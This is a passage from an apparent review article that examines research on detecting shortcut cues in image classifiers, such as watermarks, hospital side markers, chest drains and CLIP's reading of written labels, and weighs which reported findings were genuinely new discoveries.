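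A test with planted shortcuts supports the second half of that conclusion. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each with 20 percent of the images of one digit coloured. SpRAy separated the coloured images in most of the cases where the network had learned the colour. It did not reveal the colour on the digit 8, although that network had a fairly strong tendency to label coloured digits as 8. The 2026 reproducibility study also tested SpRAy on a planted colour, with half of the zeros coloured red.

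The most distinct cluster is not always the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of them. For "laptop", the most distinct cluster contained near copies of one computer-drawn picture, with different designs printed on the lid. Anders and colleagues treat the lid as a likely shortcut, but a lid is part of a laptop, so the cluster may reflect duplicates in ImageNet more than a shortcut.

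They tested several of the cues they had found by pasting each one onto every validation picture. They compared two copies of the network, both trained further on 100 of the classes. The first was trained on ordinary pictures, and the second on pictures from all classes with the cue pasted in, so that the cue no longer predicted any one class. If the network relied on the cue, the first copy should do worse than the second on the validation pictures with the cue added.

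| Class | Cue | Result on the pasted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | The pattern of cuts between pieces | The ordinary copy's accuracy collapsed; the other copy reached about 50 percent |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle | The ordinary copy did clearly worse |
| Stole | A mannequin's head | The ordinary copy did slightly worse |
| Carton | A small watermark at the bottom right | Weak effect on both copies |
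| Stole | Rounded picture corners | No marked effect on either copy |
| Garbage truck | A watermark at the bottom left | Slight effect on both copies |

The cuts between jigsaw pieces have the strongest effect in the table, but they are the weakest example of a shortcut because they are what make a picture a jigsaw puzzle. Anders and colleagues note that in many of these pictures nothing else defines the class. The Chinese characters on the cartons are a better example, since they have nothing to do with cardboard.

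The watermark on garbage truck pictures formed a clearly separate cluster and had strong heat on it, yet pasting it onto other pictures barely affected accuracy, which the researchers call somewhat surprising. Elsewhere in the paper, they observe that natural shortcut cues have less influence than triggers planted by an attacker because they nearly always appear alongside genuine signs of the class. The watermark may raise the garbage truck score in a picture of a garbage truck without being strong enough to make the model misclassify other pictures as garbage trucks.

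Some cues look different in every picture and are hard to paste. For these, the researchers estimated a direction in the network's internal activity that separated pictures with the cue from pictures without it, then shifted the activity for other pictures in that direction. For the mannequin head at one layer, this raised the average normalised score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53 and lowered the score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48. They acknowledge that these score changes show only that the direction is specific to the class, so it might represent more than the mannequin's head.

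Anders and colleagues present these cues as discoveries, along with shirt collars in a face dataset and coloured plasters in images of skin lesions. Some of these may not be shortcuts, and the rest are at most new examples of known types, since watermarks, added borders and accompanying objects had all been reported before.

### Later work

Researchers have recently used SpRAy on medical images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes clustering relevance scores from inside a network as well as input heatmaps, and notes that either way a person must decide whether an unusual cluster is a problem. It also credits SpRAy with uncovering the photographers' watermarks on horse pictures, without mentioning in that passage that people had found them first. A reader who relied on it would wrongly count the watermarks as SpRAy's discovery, much as readers have mistaken the wolf and husky example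 for a discovery.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans, reducing the scans and heatmaps to a resolution of 2 millimetres and averaging the heatmaps within each cluster. Skull-stripping means removing everything except the brain from a scan before training. Like the aeroplane border, a shortcut caused by skull-stripping comes from how people prepared the images, so it would be at most a new instance of the same kind.

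*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to models that learn without task labels. Many such models turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. Other people then build classifiers on these models, so a shortcut in one model can spread to many classifiers. The paper used a variant called BiLRP, which divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of features, one from each image. BiLRP explains one pair of images at a time, so it is closer to the 2015 practice of reading heatmaps than to SpRAy's clustering.

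Three of their finds came from this method:

- PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both images carried text annotations. A classifier built on it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the COVID-negative images from one of its two data sources.
- CLIP, a general model trained on images with captions, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner. Pasting a logo onto every picture lowered accuracy on eight kinds of truck from 85.0 to 80.5 percent.
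- CLIP and two other general models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of fish by the people in them. On a rebalanced set containing only pictures with people, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins.

The truck logo is a rediscovery. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier work had reported it for models trained with labels. Their test is still informative because pasting in the watermark had made little difference to the network that Anders and colleagues studied. The two tests used different models and different sets of classes. The X-ray text and the people with fish are at most new instances of two kinds of shortcut, added marks and accompanying objects.

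Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a model that flags a manufactured item as defective if the pixels in its photograph differ too much from those in photographs of sound items. Ordinary heatmaps put most of the relevance on the defect but some on the empty background, without showing why. The researchers then added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This step leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to fine and coarse detail separately. Most of the background's contribution came from very fine detail.

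Switching to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail confirmed that the model relied on it. The pictures were better, but the share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. This cue is a property of the whole input, and it is at most a new instance of a known dependence, since researchers already knew that image models can depend on fine detail. The added step also let LRP pick up a cue that has no location.

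Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. That claim is too strong for models that detect defects and other anomalies, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcut behaviour, at least in some cases, in every such model it studied.

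## Searching the internal features of image classifiers

SpRAy can split one cue into two clusters if the cue's position varies, as probably happened with the horse tag. Searching a network's internal features avoids this problem, because a neuron can respond to a bird feeder wherever it appears in a picture. Two research groups have searched this way for shortcuts in all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

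Both groups searched the last layer of neurons before the output. In ResNet-50, the network design they used, this layer has 2,048 neurons. The network computes its score for class k by multiplying each neuron's activity by a weight and adding the results:

score_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

Here φ_j(x) is the activity of neuron j on picture x, w_kj is the weight that connects it to class k, and b_k is a constant. Because the score is a sum, a program can calculate exactly how much each neuron contributed to it. Finding out what a neuron responds to is harder, and both groups relied on people for that.

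### Salient ImageNet: five neurons per class

Singla and Feizi built the dataset Salient ImageNet by examining an adversarially robust network, one trained on pictures altered to mislead it. Altering a picture to raise the activity of one neuron in a robust network tends to exaggerate something recognisable, such as the wires in front of a cougar, whereas in an ordinary network the changes usually look like noise or are invisible.

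For each class, one search took the training pictures that the network assigned to it, averaged each neuron's contribution to the class score over those pictures, and kept the five neurons with the highest averages. The search was designed to ignore the network's mistakes, because examining errors would miss cues that lead to right answers.

For each neuron, crowd workers then saw the five pictures that activated it most, each with a heatmap and a copy altered to increase the neuron's activity. The neuron counted as spurious for the class if most of the five workers judged that it responded to something other than the main object, and as core otherwise. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies, because flowers only accompany the butterfly.

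Singla and Feizi examined 1,160 class-neuron pairs across 232 classes and found that 160 were spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, spread across 357 classes. The researchers also checked whether each neuron's heatmaps marked the same cue in a wider set of pictures that strongly activated it. The heatmaps did so for 95.3 percent of the pairs, so five pictures were usually enough to identify what a neuron responded to.

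The evidence that networks depend on these cues is more mixed. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the loss of accuracy in ordinary networks. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious features reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percent, while noise on any of the core features reduced it by less than 5 percent. Across classes, however, four ordinary networks showed no significant difference between the two kinds of feature. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish core features from spurious ones. But noise anywhere in an image can disrupt a network, and the test doesn't show whether the cue would lead a network to predict the class if the object were missing.

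Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the crowd workers with a program. An image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one of the five neurons and the class output, and a second model measures how much of each picture the named object fills. If the object fills too little, the program labels the neuron spurious. They say their results reveal failures in Salient ImageNet, which they attribute to workers having seen only heatmaps of small regions.

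The program automatically flags when something other than the object affects the classifier's output, but a person still has to identify what it is. In one example, pictures generated to maximise the "padlock" output show a pattern of wood and no padlock.

### Neural PCA: splitting the class score

A cue that appears in a minority of pictures can matter even if its average contribution is low. Suppose one neuron adds 4 points to the hummingbird score in the 15 percent of pictures with a feeder and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a neuron that adds 1 point to every picture. But the feeder neuron accounts for far more of the variation in score among hummingbird pictures.

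Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore searched for variation around the average. Their method, class-wise neural PCA, uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. It has four steps:

1. For each training picture of class k, list the contributions of all the neurons. Call this list ψ_k(x), so that its j-th entry is w_kj φ_j(x).
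2. Subtract the average list for the class, ψ̄_k.
3. Find the directions v_1, v_2 and so on in which the remainders vary most. Each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. (They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.)
4. Compute how much each direction adds to the score: α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k) · v_l).

The full class score is then

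score_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄_k) + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every picture, so all differences in score come from the components. In the fourth step, the dot product measures how far a picture lies from the average along v_l, and the sum of the entries converts that distance into score points.

The components add up to the full difference between a picture's score and the class average. Suppose there are two neurons, and a picture's contributions exceed the class average by 2 and 1, so its score is 3 points above average. If v_1 is (0.8, 0.6) and v_2 is (−0.6, 0.8), the first component adds 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 points and the second adds 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.08, for a total of 3.

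A neural PCA component can combine many neurons, so it can isolate a cue that no single neuron represents. For "hummingbird", the component with the second-largest variation corresponds to the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the training pictures and found a feeder in 15 percent of them and part of one in another 15 percent. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for that class. But neural PCA could miss a cue that appeared with equal strength in every picture of a class, because the cue would cause no variation.

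### A synthetic image for each component

The strongest training pictures for the feeder component still contain hummingbirds, so they can't show whether the feeder is enough by itself. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore generated an image for each component. The program starts from a plain grey picture and adjusts the pixels over 200 steps to make α_l as large as possible. A limit on the total change keeps the result from becoming an extreme pattern.

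Singla and Feizi had altered real photographs that already contained the cue. When the procedure starts from a grey image instead, anything recognisable in the result comes from the network. For the hummingbird component, the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird. If the network also labels this image "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder is probably what Neuhaus and colleagues call a harmful spurious feature, one that can trigger the class without the object. The procedure needs a robust network, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.

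They computed synthetic images for the 128 components that varied most in each class and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten, along with five training pictures and their heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something outside the class, the five training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

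Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or roughly 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher flagged 337 components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed on, leaving 322 components in 233 classes. The second person checked only the flagged components, so any that the researcher had missed stayed out. Some oversights are likely, because the researcher averaged under five seconds on each of the ten components in a class.

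### Comparing the yields

| | Salient ImageNet | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Examined per class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Labelled spurious | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Yield | 12.6 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Classes with at least one | 357 | 233 |
| Who decided | The majority of five people | Two people, who had to agree |
| What counted | A feature outside the main object | A feature outside the object that also dominated the synthetic image |

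Salient ImageNet's yield per item is almost four times as high, but this doesn't show that its search was better, because the two studies differed in several ways. Salient ImageNet counted any feature outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that could trigger the class by themselves. They also examined twice as many items per class, and later items in a ranking may well yield less. The two groups also used different robust networks.

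The counts are also of neurons and components, not cues. For the class "groom", four of Salient ImageNet's five neurons responded to much the same pictures. The crowd workers labelled three of these neurons spurious and one core, and several of the votes were three to two. This could count as three finds, or as one find that the workers disagreed about. For "badger", three neurons had exactly the same five top pictures.

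To make a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues ran neural PCA on Salient ImageNet's network and took five components per class. The components overlapped much less than the neurons. For "groom", separate components captured the bride, the ceiling and lights, and the trees and bushes. The researchers say that by Salient ImageNet's looser criteria, their method yields more spurious features than the neurons, which would reverse the order in the table.

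The share of classes with a spurious feature may be more useful for planning a search than the yield per item. People judged at least one feature to be spurious in about a quarter to a third of ImageNet's classes, and the first round of labelling for neural PCA took one person less than two working days.

### Photographs that show only the cue

Robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The network that Neuhaus and colleagues searched classifies 57.4 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A shortcut in the robust network might therefore be absent from the networks people use.

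To find out, they looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by α_l, then went through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if the object was absent and three ordinary networks also assigned it to the class. This left between 77 and 179 pictures for each class they examined. All four networks labelled photographs of graffiti "freight car", photographs of eucalyptus and other plants "koala", and photographs of feeders "hummingbird". Some of the feeders had bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

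This method avoids the unnatural pictures that pasting and erasing produce, but it isolates the cue less cleanly, because a photograph of a feeder may also have the blurred green background typical of bird photography. The search for photographs also showed that "feeder" did not fully describe the cue. Many of the pictures it returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, which parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers found more photographs of them through a text search on Flickr.

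The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks got wrong, so the examples show that the mistake happens but not how often. For a smaller test that gives some idea of the frequency, they collected ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, without using any network or component to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeder pictures "hummingbird", eight of the canal pictures "gondola" and seven of the flag pictures "flagpole".

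They also used these 30 photographs to test a correction called SpuFix, which subtracts a component's positive contribution from the class score. It reduced the mistakes from six to three, from eight to four and from seven to none. Because SpuFix intervenes on the component directly, these reductions show that the component people had labelled caused many of the errors, though not that it represents only the feeder or the flag.

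A cue can also make networks confuse two ImageNet classes. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the networks label many fountains "fireboat". An ordinary accuracy test can reveal this kind of error, but not that the networks label walls with graffiti "freight car", because the test set has no class for such walls.

### Scores on Spurious ImageNet

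Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the cues they found, each for a different class. It contains 75 photographs of each cue without the class's object. Two people had to agree that each photograph met this description, and at least two of the four networks had to classify it as the class anyway.

The score for a class is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a randomly chosen picture of the real object than to a randomly chosen picture of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score 0.5. These are some of the averages over the 100 classes:

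| Network | Labels it learned from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | About 21,000 classes, then the 1,000 | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | About 21,000 classes, then the 1,000 | 0.921 |
| BEiTV2-L | About 21,000 classes | 0.951 |

The larger set of labels helps partly because it has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network that has to tell a flag from a flagpole can't treat the two as equivalent. The comparison includes no network released after about 2023, so it doesn't show how the best current models would do.

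A network can score well and still mislabel most of the cue pictures. ConvNeXt-L, trained on the larger set of labels and then the smaller, scores 0.93 on "quill", where the cue is handwriting. It still labels more than 70 percent of the handwriting pictures "quill", but with less confidence than it labels real quills. For "puck", one network in the comparison labels every cue picture "puck". The puck is tiny or invisible in many training pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the players and the rink instead.

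How the researchers selected the photographs may also distort the ranking. A photograph entered the set only if at least two of four particular networks misclassified it, which puts those four at a disadvantage against networks not used in the selection.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance on spurious cues differently and got a different ranking of networks. Within each class, they sorted real pictures of the object by how strongly the cues appeared, then compared each network's accuracy on the pictures with the strongest and weakest cues. All 89 networks they tested did worse when the cues were weak or absent. Robust networks had the smallest gaps in accuracy and CLIP models had the largest. On Spurious ImageNet, by contrast, the robust networks did worst and networks built on CLIP were among the better ones.

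These results are compatible, because a network can need a cue to recognise an object without mistaking the cue for the object, or can make that mistake without needing the cue. The CLIP models may also have differed, since those tested on Spurious ImageNet had received further training on ImageNet. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is better for testing whether a model will miss otters on land, and Spurious ImageNet is better for testing whether it will report an otter wherever there is water.

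In both studies, different networks tended to have trouble with the same classes. This suggests that the shortcuts come mainly from the training images, so a shortcut found in one network is a reason to check others trained on the same data.

### The 46 classes

Neuhaus and colleagues count 46 classes, out of the 100 in Spurious ImageNet, for which the earlier Salient ImageNet search had reported no spurious feature. These include "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car".

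The 46 percent figure is not an estimate of the share of finds that were new. The researchers did not choose at random which 100 of their 322 features to include. They needed 75 suitable photographs for each feature, which favours cues common in everyday pictures, and they may also have preferred striking examples. Applying the 46 percent to all 233 classes would therefore be a guess.

The count also compares classes, not features. Both searches reported features for the other 54 classes, but Neuhaus and colleagues point out that these may differ. Both did report the water jet for "fireboat". If the features differ for some of the other classes, 46 undercounts the features that Salient ImageNet lacked.

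For at least one of the 46 classes, "barbershop", the difference may come from the labelling and not from the search. Neuhaus and colleagues mention elsewhere that three of Salient ImageNet's five neurons for that class responded to shop fronts, as did two of their own components. Salient ImageNet's search had apparently found the shop fronts, but most of the people who looked at them judged them to be part of a barbershop. They were right if the class means the business and not just the room.

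Salient ImageNet, the earlier search, reported spurious features in 357 classes and neural PCA in 233, so in at least 124 classes only Salient ImageNet reported one. Each search misses much of what the other can find, and their overlap gives little indication of how much both missed.

A shortcut that is absent from Salient ImageNet may still have been reported elsewhere. "Mountain bike" is one of the 46, and neural PCA showed that the network used the forest. Anders and colleagues had already reported a shortcut in this class, a distinctive grey border and watermark shared by a cluster of pictures. The forest is a different cue, so it may still be a new instance. Feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus are also at most new instances.

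The same caution applies to later searches. Neuhaus and colleagues had published cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird" years before *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* used both classes as examples.

Wang and colleagues describe a racial bias in hair-colour classification that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported before. They fitted a new output layer to a robust network's existing neurons and applied it to Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to study shortcuts in classifying hair colour. Gender was already a known shortcut in this dataset. Some neurons that mattered for hair colour responded to faces. The pictures ranked highest for each of these neurons showed people of one apparent race, and those ranked lowest showed people of another.

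Wang and colleagues say only that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair, and their evidence consists of ranked pictures and heatmaps. If they are right, this is a new instance of a shortcut first revealed by automated search. It is also a cue that Singla and Feizi had doubted their own method could find, because race and gender have no single location in a picture.

### The watermark on carton pictures

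In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report discovering a watermark shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have Chinese characters across the middle, often naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the test set has them. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 48 percent of those test pictures right, compared with 76 percent for all classes.

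Anders and colleagues had already found the characters on cartons two years earlier, after SpRAy put the affected pictures in a separate cluster. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits that search with the discovery. It also notes that carton pictures often have a web address or date in the bottom right corner, which the usual cropping removes before the picture reaches the network. This may be why the small corner watermark had only a weak effect when Anders and colleagues pasted it onto other pictures.

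Li and colleagues rediscovered the watermark, however they came across it. When Anders and colleagues found it, it was a new shortcut of the same kind as the horse tag.

Li and colleagues added much broader evidence that networks rely on watermarks. They laid a transparent watermark over every ImageNet test picture and tested a wide range of networks. Its characters spell the Chinese word for "shortcut", not a factory's name, so a network that responds to it is responding more to the presence of a watermark than to its wording. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and the average drop across all the networks was 10.7 points.

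The overall loss of 26.7 points exaggerates the shortcut. Across all test pictures, ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the loss probably came from characters covering the object or pushing the network towards other classes. The result for carton pictures is more convincing, because adding the watermark to them raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, and merely covering the object would have lowered it.

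The evidence for CLIP is weaker. Without further training on ImageNet, its accuracy on carton pictures rose by 12 to 16 points, but this is only six to eight pictures, because the standard test set has 50 per class. In the version trained on OpenAI's own data, the average probability for "carton" on those pictures rose by less than 2 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train other CLIP models, and suggest this as the cause.

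The watermark also affects other classes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces it to particular filters inside a network that recognises safes. The researchers switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark and found that these had helped the network, but that it could often recognise a safe without them. They then searched for other classes that used the same filters and concluded that several share the shortcut. *Mark My Words*, a 2023 workshop paper, reports reliance on the watermark for "monitor", "broom" and "apron" as well as "safe".

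Researchers now plant similar watermarks to test ways of removing shortcuts. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a network learned to tell land birds from water birds using both the background and a stock-photo watermark. Training it to ignore one of these cues made it rely more on the other. Li and colleagues had found the same effect and compared it to Whac-A-Mole. A team that fixes a shortcut should therefore run its search again on the corrected model.

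### The baseball and the written label

For *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), researchers recorded an image classifier's internal activity at one random position in each of a million pictures. A program placed similar patterns of activity close together on a map and generated a small image for each part of it. In the part where the activity favoured the label "great white shark", the researchers noticed something that looked like a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark.

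This counts as an automated search because nobody had told the program to look for baseballs, and the pasted picture confirms the effect. But it probably isn't a shortcut, since baseballs don't accompany sharks in photographs. The effect more likely arises because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's teeth and gums, which are part of the animal. The network was using a reasonable cue too crudely, so the find gets none of the three grades.

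*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP by generating images to activate them and looking at the pictures that activated them most. Some neurons responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that CLIP might classify an object by a word written on it. When the researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod.

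The visualisations revealed the cue, people recognised it, and the test with the note confirmed it. The finding was only partly surprising, because CLIP's developers had already reported that the model could read text in pictures. Goh and colleagues showed that this text could make the model misclassify the object in the picture.

Under the grading rule, the written label is a new instance of a known kind of shortcut, in which the cue is a word that accompanies the class in the world. Packages and shop signs often name what they contain or sell. The names of religious and ethnic groups in toxic comments are the same kind of cue. Of the three finds, the written label still has the strongest claim to be a new kind, because it works through its meaning, so anyone with a pen can choose which wrong answer the model gives, whereas the carton watermark favours one class whatever it says. The label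 would be a new kind only under a rule that separated words in pictures from words in text.

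## Hospital marks and other shortcuts in medical scans

When taking a chest X-ray, the technician places a small metal marker in the corner of the view to show the patient's left or right side. Different hospitals use different markers, so a network that can distinguish the markers can identify the hospital. This can help it predict a disease, because some hospitals see far more cases of that disease than others.

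People who work with scans know a good deal about how hospitals make them, so they often suspect a shortcut before running any search. In the best-known cases, they suspected something broad, such as the hospital or the data source, and a program's output supplied the detail. This makes it hard to separate what people suspected from what a search found.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia work equally well at hospitals they were not trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They mainly measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it,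 which is 0.5 for guessing.

A network trained on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new scans from those two sources combined, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. When researchers tested it on each of its own sources separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on NIH scans. This pattern suggests that the network may have relied on recognizing the hospital, which helps only when the test mixes hospitals.

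Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. In the pooled data, Mount Sinai supplied about 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 percent of the rest. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, regardless of how the lungs look, should reach an AUC of about 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it reached 0.861.

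The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. To see which parts of the image it used, they computed heatmaps for 100 NIH X-rays, dividing each into 49 regions. On average, each of about 36 regions was enough on its own to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners contributed most, and in individual X-rays the metal marker stood out.

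These heatmaps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. They show that the marker helps identify the hospital, but nobody erased or swapped markers to see whether the pneumonia score changed. Erasing them might not have helped much, since most of the image also identified the hospital.

There is better evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on differences between hospitals in general. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with equal numbers of patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new pictures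 from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 pictures there showed pneumonia, but all four training sets with unequal rates produced a large gap between the two scores.

The marker is at most a new example of the same kind of shortcut as the horse tag. It was also only partly found by search, because the researchers chose to look for signs of the hospital and the heatmaps then showed them one.

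In another test, a network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The perfect score showed that a cue existed, but the researchers identified it only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

### COVID-19 and its two sources of pictures

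In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) strongly suspected from the start that COVID-19 detectors were using shortcuts. Many early detectors had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. The researchers trained similar networks on 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

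Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the other collection. The researchers had not expected this, because the Spanish positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with a stricter label that counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

To find the cues, the researchers first examined heatmaps of the detector, then trained a pair of image generators called a CycleGAN. One generator, G, turns negative X-rays into pictures that look like the positive ones, and the other, F, does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators to reproduce every visible difference between the groups. Training also keeps F(G(x)) close to the original picture x, which discourages unrelated changes. Comparing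 a picture before and after conversion shows what distinguishes the groups.

| Cue | Heatmaps | Generated images | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side markers | Often highlighted | Often added or removed | Yes |
| Arrows and other annotations | Highlighted | Often added or removed | No |
| Edges of the picture | Highlighted | Brightness changed | No |
| Position of the shoulders | Often highlighted | Not reported separately | Yes |
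| Diaphragm and outline of the heart | Highlighted | Not reported | No |
| Cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign | Lungs sometimes highlighted | Increased or reduced | No |

The generated images showed the direction of a change, such as cloudier lungs, while a heatmap could only mark the lungs. But the generators learned from the two groups of pictures without using the detector, so their images show which cues were available, not which ones it used. The detector did assign the converted pictures to their new class, so the changes together were enough to change its classification, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

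DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to test how individual features affected the detector's output. In the example they report in detail, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive X-rays, raised its odds about 700-fold.

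The side marker is a rediscovery, since Zech and colleagues had already reported markers on X-rays from the NIH, which supplied all the negative pictures in the first collection. The COVID-19 paper cites their work. The position of the shoulders is at most a new example of a property of the whole picture that comes from how hospitals collected the data. In both cases, people already suspected the data source. The researchers might not have needed a model to notice the markers, since averaging the pictures from each source made the differences visible.

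Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every cue. The researchers found that patient position differed in the same way in both collections, so a detector could use it and still do well on outside data. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in scans from new hospitals, which would help a detector wherever one sex tests positive more often.

Researchers still pool pictures in this way. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) reports that a check of image sources found that every image of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was 1,024 pixels wide, while the images of six other classes were 512 wide. Width alone separated the disease from the other classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images. The difference could be found from the file headers, without a heatmap, but this count doesn't establish that the classifiers used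 it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets for named cues by training a separate network to detect each one. It found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection, but not in three datasets that medical professionals assembled.

### Chest drains and the lungs without them

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared a radiologist's review of a network's errors with an automatic grouping of the same images.

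The radiologist looked at NIH X-rays that the network had misclassified and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test X-rays for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80 percent of the cases had drains.

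Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018, even before the radiologist's review, that a network might detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. They credited the observation to someone else.

For the automatic search, the researchers used the network's internal features to divide all the pneumothorax pictures in the test set into two, three, four or five clusters. For each number of clusters, they chose the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring any with 100 pictures or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the pictures in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error cluster.

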